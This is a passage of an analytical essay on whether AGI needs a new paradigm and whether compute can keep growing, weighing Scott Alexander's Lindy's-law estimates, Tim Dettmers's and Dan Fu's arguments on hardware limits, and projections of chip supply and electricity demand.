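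More compute can make up for poor data efficiency where data is plentiful. On the web or in a simulated game, a developer can use another million examples. More compute helps much less when a model has to learn the habits of one company or laboratory, which may produce only a few examples a week. Models are still weak at long jobs that depend on the details of one setting, which fits this explanation, but their scores on those jobs are rising quickly, so it is too early to say that transformers have reached a limit.

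### How long a new paradigm might take

Suppose the sceptics are right and AGI needs something new. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argued that this would not necessarily delay it much. He estimated the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something's expected future lifetime is about as long as its past one. One version puts the chance that a situation which has lasted *a* years will last another *t* years at

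a / (a + t)

Because the transformer was nine years old, Alexander estimated an even chance that another advance of that size would arrive within nine years and a 25% chance that it would arrive within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010, he estimated an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He noted that people who think language models are enough often expect AGI in a similar period of about three to five years. He considered his estimates cautious because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them.

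The rule is very sensitive to which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, when Moravec and McCarthy were arguing, the rule would have given an even chance of the next landmark by 1985, 25 years before it arrived. The rule implied a 21% chance of waiting from 1976 until at least 2010, so the delay does not refute it, but a forecast compatible with almost any outcome is weak evidence. The next big advance might also fail to supply what current systems lack for AGI.

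Alexander's point about hardware is more persuasive. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up. Companies now have the computers, so they could quickly train a very large model with any new design they believed in. He also thinks laboratories have little reason to risk a new approach while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, and scaling would continue from there.

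This assumes that one of those proposals would work. Byrnes thinks the important algorithm is still undiscovered, and laboratories that have neglected alternatives may have few good ones ready. The new method would also have to run well on chips designed with transformers in mind, a problem Hooker called the hardware lottery. If Alexander is right, though, a missing idea could be the last obstacle to AGI but delay it only briefly, because developers would already have built the computers it needed.

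### Whether compute can keep growing

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making models run on less hardware, argued that scaling had only one or two years left. He accepted that larger models perform better, but each equal gain in performance takes several times more compute than the last, and for years better GPUs supplied most of the increase. Dettmers believes that GPU performance for the price stopped improving much around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and arithmetic with fewer bits. Arithmetic has already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, which leaves little room for further reduction. He expected the remaining gains from connecting chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027.

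Moving data is the main physical problem Dettmers describes. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a larger memory is on average farther from the circuits that use it, and so slower. Most of a modern chip is already memory. He says a company could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 operations a second, but the memory could not deliver numbers fast enough for it to run at that speed.

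Dettmers does not expect a new architecture to help much either. A transformer uses simple calculations to combine nearby information and attention to gather distant information. He considers this design close to the best that hardware allows, with only small gains left. He therefore thinks compute and architecture are running into the same physical limits. His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to remain limited because real-world training data is expensive.

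Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that rents out computing power, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case. Major training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and inference often used less than 10%. Fu expected better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the rest. He also noted that existing models had been trained on older hardware, so nobody had seen what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs could produce.

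Using all of the unused capacity would make training five times faster, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic might double the speed again, for a tenfold gain. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year after 2020, and growth at that rate would use up a tenfold gain in about 22 months. Some of the capacity will also stay unused because chips often sit idle while they wait for data, the problem Dettmers described. Fu was right that more growth was available, but better utilization alone could not have sustained it for long. The two debated these points again on the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*.

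Computing capacity grew a great deal in the following year. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next. Epoch AI also found that newer chips can improve inference by much more than the increase in their FLOP/s, which counts against the claim that chips have stopped getting better. Dettmers's two-year deadline has not passed, but the first year brought record scores, and scaling did not stop.

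Even so, the largest training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If they grew 3.6-fold a year while new chip capacity grew 2.5-fold, their share of that capacity would rise by 44% a year. Starting from 5%, their share would reach 100% after about eight years, leaving no new capacity for customers.

Electricity could run short sooner. If Dettmers is right and chips stop becoming more energy-efficient, a developer that starts with a one-gigawatt data centre and increases its compute 3.6-fold a year would need about 600 gigawatts after five years. That is more than the average electricity use of the United States. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level after seven years. Longer training runs and more efficient algorithms would delay this, and better chips could delay it much longer. But the growth of the early 2020s can't continue through the 2030s on hardware like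 today's.

Companies may stop building larger models before then because the models no longer repay their cost. Dettmers pointed to Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose models had come close to the leading ones with far fewer resources. If better methods bring larger gains than better hardware, he argued, an expensive data centre becomes a liability. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models with airliners. Airliners had become faster for decades, and in the 1960s Boeing gave the 747 less priority than the supersonic passenger jet it was developing. Concorde later showed that supersonic passenger flight was possible, but it cost too much for most travellers, and airliners today fly no faster than the 747 did.
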